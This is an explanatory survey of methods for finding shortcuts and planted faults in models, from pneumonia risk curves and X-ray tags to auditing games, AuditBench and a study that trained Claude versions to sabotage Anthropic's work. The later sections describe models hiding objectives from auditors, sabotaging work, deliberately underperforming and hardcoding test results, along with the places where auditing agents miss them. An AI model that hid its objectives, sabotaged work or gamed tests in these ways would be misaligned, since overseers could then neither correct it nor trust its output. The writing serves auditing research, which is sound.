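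## How are unexpected trends and spurious correlations found when nobody knows what to look for?

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag in an image can paint over the tag and run the model again. To find a fault that nobody suspects, the auditor has to look at everything the model has learned or have software search for patterns. Such faults are easiest to find in tabular models, which take their inputs from the columns of a table, because the auditor can check the effect of each column in turn.

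### Response curves and the asthma rule

A response curve shows how a model's prediction changes as one input changes, such as a patient's age. A generalised additive model consists entirely of such curves:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each input x has its own curve f, which the model learns from the data. The number b is a constant, and a fixed formula turns the score into a probability. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs.

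Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model of this kind on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.9% died. It used 46 inputs to predict the risk of death, so that a hospital could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Most curves looked sensible. For example, the curve for age rose from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. But a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, although doctors consider asthma dangerous for people with pneumonia.

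An earlier project had found the same pattern in the mid-1990s. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a rule-learning program produced the asthma rule, and the team asked its doctors about it. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data, because hospitals would have admitted most of these patients immediately. Caruana and colleagues add that asthma patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Intensive care was not among the model's inputs, so its benefit appeared in the curve for asthma. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would lose the care that had lowered their death rate.

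The test set had the same fault. Its asthma patients had also received intensive care, so a model that predicts low risk for them scores better.

The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. The team could have fixed the asthma fault in a network, for instance by leaving out the asthma column, but they chose logistic regression because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

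With an additive model, an expert can see such a curve and delete or redraw it. In the 2015 comparison, the additive model with pair terms was as accurate as the less transparent methods. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for the best of them, a form of boosted trees.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had received earlier or more intensive care too. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data had no patients in that range. Staff had apparently recorded normal heart rates as 0, which was the value for 91% of the patients.

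Caruana (2022) writes in slides for a talk that the pneumonia model would suit a health insurer despite such patterns, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, while a doctor has to decide what care to give. He also advises looking for jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human decisions. For example, if doctors start a treatment once a blood test passes 100, the risk curve may drop at 100.

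### Curves for correlated variables

Response curves are less reliable when inputs are correlated. Suppose two columns, A and B, always have the same value. The risk scores 2A, A + B and 3A − B are then identical for every patient, but B has no effect in the first, raises the risk in the second and lowers it in the third. When two columns are nearly identical, chance can determine which version the model learns. The auditor should look at the curves for correlated inputs together, and retrain the model on random resamples of the data to see whether the curves change shape. Caruana and colleagues trained their model on 100 resamples to draw error bars around each curve.

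A neural network has no built-in curves, so the auditor has to calculate them. The simplest method, partial dependence, sets one input to the value v for every patient and averages the predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, other inputs of patient i)

Correlation between features causes a different problem here. To calculate the curve for body weight at 40 kg, the auditor sets every patient's weight to 40 kg, even for a man two metres tall. The model has never trained on such a patient, so its prediction may be meaningless, but the average still includes it.

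Accumulated local effects avoid most of these impossible patients. The auditor takes only the patients who weigh between 40 and 45 kg, calculates how much the prediction changes when their weight is set to 45 kg instead of 40, and averages the changes. The auditor repeats this for each weight range and plots the running total of the averages as a curve. The method needs enough patients in every range, the choice of ranges is subjective, and very strong correlations can still make the curve misleading.

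### Searching for groups with many errors

An image has no columns to plot, but an auditor can search for groups of images on which the model makes unusually many mistakes. This is called slice discovery. A slice, or blindspot, is a group that shares a recognisable property, such as "X-rays without a tag". Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, describe a method called PlaneSpot:

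1. Run labelled test images of one class through the model and record the activations in its last layer before the output.
2. Compress each image's activations into two numbers, so that similar images lie close together on a plane.
3. Add the model's confidence in the correct class as a third number, with a weight that determines how much it matters.
4. Sort the resulting points into clusters.
5. Rank the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

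A person then looks at the top clusters and tries to describe what the images in each have in common. In the hospital tag example, the test set has 500 images of sick patients, and the model gets the 25 untagged ones wrong. If those 25 form a cluster, the cluster's error rate is 100% and its score is 25. A cluster of 200 images with ten errors would score 0.5.

The description needs testing on new images, because the search favours images that the model got wrong. If a model recognises 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a search that returned only the other 10% would make the model's accuracy on such photographs look like zero.

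To test several of these methods, Plumb and colleagues planted blindspots by mislabelling chosen groups of training images. PlaneSpot did best, finding on average 88% of the blindspots in simple computer-generated pictures and 48% in photographs, even though the criteria for success were more lenient for photographs. All the methods did worse when a model had several blindspots, often because they merged two into one cluster. Narrow blindspots, such as "elephants with people", were also harder to find than broad ones, such as "zebras". Slice discovery depends on the model making errors on the test set. If every sick patient's image had a tag and no healthy patient's did, a model that relied on the tag would make no errors, so slice discovery would find nothing.

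### Writing suspicions as rules

UNMASK is a program that searches for shortcuts in text classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested it mainly on a task with pairs of sentences. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. An easy way to write a contradiction is to add a word such as "not", so a classifier might learn to look for negations instead of comparing the sentences. UNMASK works as follows:

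1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and suggests patterns in the wording. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any example.
2. A second language model checks the code, the first rewrites faulty rules, and the program merges duplicates. This reduced 625 suggestions to 172.
3. The program divides the examples into two samples. In the first, it looks for rules with a statistical link to a label, correcting for the number of tests. It then tests these rules again in the second sample, which removes many that passed by chance. It also drops rules that predict the label poorly or are true of nearly all examples with that label, groups rules that tend to occur together, and keeps the ten best.
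4. For each remaining rule, the program checks examples where the rule is true but the label is different, such as pairs with a negation that are not contradictions. It continues only if the classifier chooses the linked label more often for these pairs than for pairs without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, makes a counterfactual edit, which is a minimal change that removes the pattern but leaves the correct answer the same. The rule's own code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
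6. The program compares the classifier's probability for the linked label before and after the edits. It counts the rule as verified if the average fall is statistically significant and larger than three percentage points.

The measure of association in step 3 is the odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no association. Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never", but their detailed results give this figure for a rule covering 21 negation words, including "never", "no" and "not". The rule is true of 31.6% of contradictions and about 13.9% of other pairs, the second percentage being calculated from the published figures. The odds are 0.316/0.684 = 0.46 for contradictions and 0.139/0.861 = 0.16 for other pairs, a ratio of 2.86.

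UNMASK verified nine of the ten rules for BERT, a language model from 2018, and six for RoBERTa, a later version with more training. The table shows five of the ten rules.

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Verified for BERT | Verified for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implied | 3.49 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
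| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| The hypothesis has a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| The sentences have opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | No | No |

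An odds ratio describes a pattern in the data, and only the edits show whether a classifier uses that pattern. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same sentences, so their odds ratios were identical, but RoBERTa did not depend on three of the patterns that BERT used. An auditor who stopped at step 3 would have reported the same ten shortcuts for both models.

The rule with the highest odds ratio failed verification for both classifiers, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as a pattern in the data that the classifiers do not use. That conclusion is doubtful for BERT, which may well use the pattern. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the verified rules. The rule must therefore have failed on statistical significance, probably because it is true of only 1% of contradictions, which left few examples to edit.

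Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to two collections of film reviews, which BERT had to classify as praise or criticism. The rules, which covered words such as "superb" and "stupid", had average odds ratios of about 5. Five rules from one collection and eight from the other had enough examples to test, and UNMASK verified none of them. The average change in probability was less than one point. They expected this because such words express the opinion that the classifier is meant to detect. The test does not show their further claim that models have learned to ignore these correlations, because each edit had to preserve the reviewer's opinion. GPT-4o could therefore replace "superb" with other praise, and a classifier that responds to praise in general would give the same answer.

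UNMASK verified all ten rules for both classifiers on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Six of the rules contained words for groups of people, such as religious or racial groups, although mentioning a group does not make a comment toxic. A simpler search for the single words most strongly linked to toxicity returned only insults. But the UNMASK rule with the largest effect, about 67 points for BERT, also covered insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. UNMASK can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether that dependence is a fault.

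The edits are fairly reliable, as 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct answer when checked. However, an edit can change other properties of the text, and by default UNMASK removes several overlapping patterns together. The measured fall is therefore an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. The program also cannot find a shortcut, such as a style or a topic, that nobody can write as a simple rule.

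Ravuru and Srivastava then used the rules to retrain the classifiers and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading clue. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test by at most 1.2 points. The HANS score varied by about four points across three training runs. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.08 points.

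The first three steps also work on data for training or testing large language models. In RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers to prompts, UNMASK found that the two often differed in length and formatting. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model on these patterns, so the result concerns only the data.

### Counterfactual edits to images

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, apply a similar idea to images. Their program, Detect, uses an image generator with thousands of internal controls, many of which change one visible property, such as a person's eyebrows. Detect finds the controls that most affect the classifier's score, changes them one at a time, and uses a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to classify each change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If an irrelevant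 change moves the score by more than a set amount, Detect reports a spurious feature. In one task, the classifier identified whether a person was wearing glasses. Changing the eyebrows, the facial expression or the sunlight lowered the classifier's confidence and sometimes caused a wrong answer.

The generator's controls are not fully independent, so changing the eyebrows may slightly alter the glasses too. When an edit clearly changes something relevant, Detect treats the whole edit as relevant. This avoids false alarms, but it means Detect can miss a shortcut that always changes with a relevant feature. Detect also cannot test a property the generator never learned to draw.

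### Training on the wrong labels

Two control experiments test for shortcuts by training new versions of a model. The first is for data with many images from few patients. If images from the same patient are in both the training and test sets, a model can recognise the patient and repeat the label. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) detects this by randomly reassigning the labels by patient, so that all images from one patient still share a label, then training and testing a new model in the same way as the original. The new labels are unrelated to disease, so a sound model should fail to predict them. If the new model scores as well as the original, the original score is no evidence that the model can detect the disease.

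Repeating this with M different assignments, including the true one, gives a p-value:

p = (number of assignments that score at least as well as the true labels) / M

A small p-value means that few false assignments do as well as the true one. With few patients, p cannot be small, even if there are thousands of images. Six patients can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible value is 1/10. Twelve patients can form two groups of six in 462 ways, so the smallest value is about 0.002.

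Wadduwage and colleagues tried the test on handwritten digits. A network distinguished the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 with high accuracy, but it did about as well when the researchers divided the ten digits in other ways, because it only had to learn which digits belonged to which group. When they rotated the digits 0 to 4 by about 45 degrees, only the original grouping separated rotated digits from unrotated ones, and the network scored significantly better on it than on the others.

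Reassigning the labels can show that a model recognises individual patients, but not that a feature linked to the true labels is the right one. Reassignment breaks the labels' link with the hospital tag as well as with the disease, so a model that reads the tag would do well on the true labels and badly on the reassigned ones. Because that model would also get a low p-value, Wadduwage and colleagues go too far in concluding that a low p-value indicates a true relationship that will generalise.

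### Making a model encode an attribute more or less strongly

The second control experiment tests a particular attribute, such as age. A probe might show that an X-ray model contains information about age, but not that the model uses it. Age is also a real risk factor for many diseases, so using it is not necessarily wrong. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, address this by training models on two tasks at once. One output predicts the disease and the other predicts the attribute, and both use the same earlier layers. The update to those layers follows the gradient:

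∇L_disease + λ∇L_attribute

Training strengthens the information about age in the shared layers when λ is positive and weakens it when λ is negative. The auditor trains a series of models with different values of λ and measures how well each predicts age and how much its performance differs between age groups.

Suppose a model misses more cases among older patients than among younger ones. If the gap is 4 points when the model encodes age weakly, 8 at a medium strength and 12 when it encodes age strongly, that is evidence that the model uses age as a shortcut. If the gap is 8 points at all three strengths, the cause is probably something else, such as too few older patients in the training data. Brown and colleagues applied this test to X-rays and skin images, and in some cases found that shortcuts were not responsible for the unfairness.

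The test requires records of the attribute, so it is suited to checking a suspicion from one of the searches above or from a data check such as G-AUDIT. It also examines a family of newly trained models, so an auditor with a single finished model can only assume that it behaves like those models.

### Testing at an outside site

Testing a model on data from another hospital can reveal a shortcut without anyone having to guess what it is. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did this with models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They followed the design of several published models and trained models on each of two datasets. In the first, the COVID-negative images came from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, and the positive ones came mostly from figures in scientific articles. The second used only images from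 one region of Spain, though the positive and negative images still came from separate collections. They tested each model on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other.

| Training data | AUC on held-out images | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sources | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| One Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first model's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, fell by about half, from 0.492 to 0.26, and the second model's fell by about 60%. Collecting all the images in one region had not prevented the problem. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's complexity is an unlikely cause. DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether the datasets defined a positive case differently, but the gap remained when they counted as positive only the X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

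The drop in the scores did not show which features the models used. To find possible features, DeGrave and colleagues trained another pair of networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. Such networks learn to change whatever distinguishes the two groups, including features that nobody has thought of. This pair changed the lungs, as it should, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Heatmaps also highlighted the letters.

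The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image, it fell from 99.995% to 98.7%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. These results are strong evidence that the letters affected the model's output for these two images, but they do not show how much of the model's overall score depended on the letters.

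A lower score on data from another site does not always mean the model relied on a shortcut. *NeuroPlast* (2026) describes a pneumonia model trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou, China. On images from Qatar and Bangladesh, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%, but its AUC was still 0.949. It ranked the patients well, and most of its errors were false alarms, so a different threshold might have recovered much of the lost accuracy. A drop can also be hard to detect when the outside site has few cases. Zech and colleagues found significantly lower outside scores in three of their five comparisons for pneumonia. The other two tested models on the Indiana images, few of which showed pneumonia.

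Other shortcuts, such as chest drains, work at both hospitals, so the model still scores well on outside images. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in outside images as well as in images from the source they were trained on. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could gain accuracy at both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease explain only a minority of their models' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining score on outside images came from such shortcuts.

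The same question applies to models that do well at outside sites. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports a model with an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes tests of collections from the same three sources, using networks trained to detect a single kind of shortcut. These networks could not tell positive from negative images by contrast or sharpness in any of the three, although they could in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists. Contrast and sharpness are therefore unlikely to explain the 2022 model's stable scores. An auditor could test that model separately on men and women to find out whether it relied on patients' sex.

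## How often do these examinations find a planted fault?

An auditor who finds no faults in a real model can't tell whether the model is sound or the search missed something. Researchers can therefore test the audit method on models with planted faults, which are defects they put in on purpose, so they know what the method should find. They can also include sound models to see how often the method raises a false alarm.

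A method's detection rate and false alarm rate both matter. Suppose researchers train ten X-ray models to rely on a hospital tag and ten that don't, and a method flags eight of the faulty models and three of the sound ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 30%. If one in ten models in practice relied on a tag, then in every 100 models the method would flag 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

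### Explanations of image models

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested heatmaps, concept activation vectors and influence functions on networks that classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of only one class. For example, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

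A model may ignore a planted signal, so the researchers first measured how strongly each model relied on it. For a signal s linked to class j, their spurious score is:

score = P( f(x + s) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class the model gives to an image x without the signal, and x + s is the same image with the signal. If a model puts 200 untagged X-rays in older age groups, but moves 180 of them to the pre-puberty group once they have a tag, its score is 0.9. The researchers classed a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

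They then made three comparisons:

1. **Known signal.** How closely does a faulty model's explanation of a tagged image match the ideal one, which highlights only the tag?
2. **Unknown signal.** How similar are the explanations from faulty and sound models when the images have no tag? If they look alike, the auditor gets no warning.
3. **False alarms.** How closely does a sound model's explanation of a tagged image match the faulty model's explanation, or the ideal one?

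The measure of visual similarity used for heatmaps equals 1 for identical images. Here, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 count as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely the heatmaps of tagged images matched the ideal heatmap for a model that relies on the tag.

| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dog breeds, faulty model | Dog breeds, sound model |
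|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An auditor who knew about the tag could see it in the faulty models' heatmaps, but the heatmaps of sound models, which did not use the tag, highlighted it too. For dog breeds, the plain gradient method's heatmaps matched the tag slightly better in sound models than in faulty ones, so a bright tag would have been almost no evidence that a model was faulty.

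On untagged hand X-rays, the heatmaps from faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps cannot alert a user to an unknown tag. But 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity on their own scale, so those heatmaps did differ. The difference would still be of little use to an auditor, who has no sound version of the model for comparison and would not see a tag in an untagged image. All the heatmap methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was the signal.

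Concept activation vectors were less prone to false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Testing only ordinary concepts did not distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top when the model was faulty, but only if the auditor knew to start from a tagged image.

The paper also reports a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They saw a dog-breed model's predictions, with one type of explanation or none, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some were warned about possible spurious signals. Only the group that received both the warning and concept activation vectors rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2.

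Without a warning, people gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with any type of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. With influence functions, people were just as cautious about the sound model, which they also rated 3.

### A newer test, on sound recordings

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested a method that doesn't require suspecting a particular shortcut in advance. They trained five classifiers, each for a different target sound, such as applause, that came with a second sound, such as laughter, in the training recordings. They trained five more on recordings without the second sound. Four of the five sound pairings produced a shortcut. For example, the classifier for liquids had an average recall of 0.85 on a test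 set where the liquid recordings also had female speech, and 0.58 where they did not, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The program masks parts of a recording to find which ones affect the output most, and keeps the top tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model looks for concepts that recur across 30 recordings, and the program keeps those on which at least three of the six models agree.

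The program clearly identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter, male speech and, for the liquids, "speaking". For bird recordings with wind, it reported only a "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the recordings to recognise the wind. None of the planted sounds appeared in the results for the five models without planted shortcuts. This is a weak test for false alarms, because the recordings used for those models apparently did not contain the planted sounds. Adebayo and colleagues set a harder test by showing the tag to models without the planted fault. The program also returned "explosion" and "beep" for one of the five models, which recognised applause. An auditor who did not know which models had planted shortcuts would have had to investigate both.

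### Searches for groups of errors

Plumb and colleagues used planted blindspots to compare PlaneSpot with three other slice discovery methods. A cluster of images counted as part of a blindspot if at least 80% of the cluster's images belonged to that blindspot. A blindspot counted as found if such clusters together contained at least 80% of its images. For photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

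| Method | Blindspots found, generated pictures | False clusters, generated pictures | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The rates of false clusters leave out models in which a method found no blindspot. The researchers could not calculate these rates for photographs because a cluster outside the planted blindspots might be a real fault that nobody had planted.

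Someone still has to describe what the images in a cluster have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with 15 computer science students. The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in photographs and used the errors it made naturally, without planting any faults. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images, chosen by PlaneSpot, by Domino or at random from the network's errors, and described where the network did badly, for example "broccoli on pizza".

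The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its usual accuracy for that object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of those (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

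A description that fitted its group well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from the two methods. The study can't show how many faults the students missed, because nobody has a complete list of the network's natural faults.

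### Auditing games with language models

In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another group, which doesn't know what the fault is, investigates. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which a language model had a hidden objective of pleasing reward models. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. One technique that worked was examining the features of a sparse autoencoder.

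Three successes in four attempts give only a rough estimate of how often teams find a planted fault. Even if the teams had been equally skilled and equipped, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%. More trials are hard to run because the same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, and there are few expert auditors to replace them.

Software can repeat the game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an investigator agent, a language model that can question the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the same game in 13% of runs, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning, and outside auditors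 often have neither. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used this game while developing it.

Another of its agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours. It did this by producing many potentially concerning transcripts, which a person then had to review.

### AuditBench

A single game covers only one fault, whereas *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing expected test results into code. It contains 56 models, each with one of these behaviours, and they do not usually admit to it when asked. Each behaviour has four versions because the researchers planted it with either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and made the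 concealment either weaker or stronger.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. Each set of tools had 896 runs, 16 per target model.

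| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools are all black-box. In text completion, the target model continues a piece of plain text outside the usual chat format, where its output may reveal information that stays hidden when it responds as an assistant. With a prefilled answer, the investigator writes the opening of the model's answer and the model continues from there. With automatic prompts, another language model writes many varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. Without automatic prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat, with success rates of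 34.5% to 35.0%.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with weaker concealment, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations with stronger concealment. For the latter, no tool's success rate was more than 2.1 percentage points above that of chat. Text completion with automatic prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models. Those models had learned the behaviour from text of that form, so the overall figure of 58.0% partly reflects the researchers' choice of training data.

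Sparse autoencoders added little for any of the four versions, although they helped with some behaviours. One of these was scepticism towards particular laws on AI. In a document-trained model with weaker concealment, chat alone revealed it in one of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, and text completion with automatic prompts raised it to 15. No white-box tool helped to find another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Generated user messages with automatic prompts revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

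Nine wrong guesses do not lower the investigator's score if the tenth is right, so these detection rates do not show how often it would report a fault in a model that has none. The base model may also have had faults of its own, and correctly guessing one of those would count as wrong.

### Why useful tools did not help the investigator

Some tools produced relevant evidence without raising the investigator's success rate, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. This was partly because the investigator did not make good use of the tools. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and when it could prefill an answer, it often chose an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. The automatic prompts helped because they did this work for the investigator.

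Other tools misled the investigator. Steering towards honesty often made the target model admit to misconduct it did not engage in, and the investigator spent time on these false leads. With the Petri transcripts, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it tested ideas taken from the transcripts. This helped it identify some behaviours but made others harder to identify. It identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but models that withhold information to protect animals in 37, down from 60.

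The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For a model that writes expected test results into its code, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for hardcoded test results. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this, but the investigator took it for flattery.

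A more capable investigator might close some of this gap, so AuditBench is better evidence of what Claude Haiku 4.5 can do with these tools than of what an expert could do. But better questioning may not reveal every fault. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Telling faulty models from sound ones

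In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used two sound versions as controls. An automated agent tested all five with the settings Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A researcher who did not know which versions had been trained to sabotage then had two hours to study the results.

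The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was a saboteur and less than 50% confidence that any control was. Random guessing with a coin would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so the result is encouraging but rests on very few models. The task was also easier than it might have been, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour from auditors and their sabotage spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic.

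The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually scored individual transcripts correctly, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. If ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 9 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average is 2.035. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

The controls behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. Average scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from a released model. A planted fault is therefore harder to detect when the comparison models also misbehave.

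### Planted faults and accidental ones

The detection rate for planted faults predicts the rate for accidental ones well only if the two kinds of fault are alike. For image models, Plumb and colleagues say it is unclear whether natural blindspots differ from those they planted by mislabelling images. Of their 90 models trained on photographs, they excluded the 25 that did not learn all the intended blindspots, so the results may favour methods that are good at finding faults that are easy to plant. PlaneSpot did better than Domino on planted blindspots in photographs, but the students who studied natural errors were right more often with Domino. The two studies measured different things, so planting may not explain the difference, but choosing a method from either ranking alone would be risky.

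Researchers usually plant a fault in a language model by briefly training it further on a narrow subject, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. An accidental fault may be more spread out. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. A model organism is a model with a behaviour planted for study. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often.

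The white-box tools still did much better on some versions than on others. In the most realistic version, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original post-training. Models trained this way were among the hardest to interpret with steering and with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Quirks were also harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models that had learned it directly.

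If accidental faults are more like the realistic planted faults, many published results for white-box tools are too optimistic. However, the evidence comes from models with only about a billion parameters. Researchers often mix unrelated text into the training data to make a planted fault more realistic, but this did not work reliably. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the fault harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

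Planting a fault crudely can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training taught them to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and some no longer gave any reasons, so an auditor could learn nothing by asking for them. The researchers retrained the models with a method that did less damage to their other abilities. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most at revealing the rule where general knowledge and conversation recovered most.

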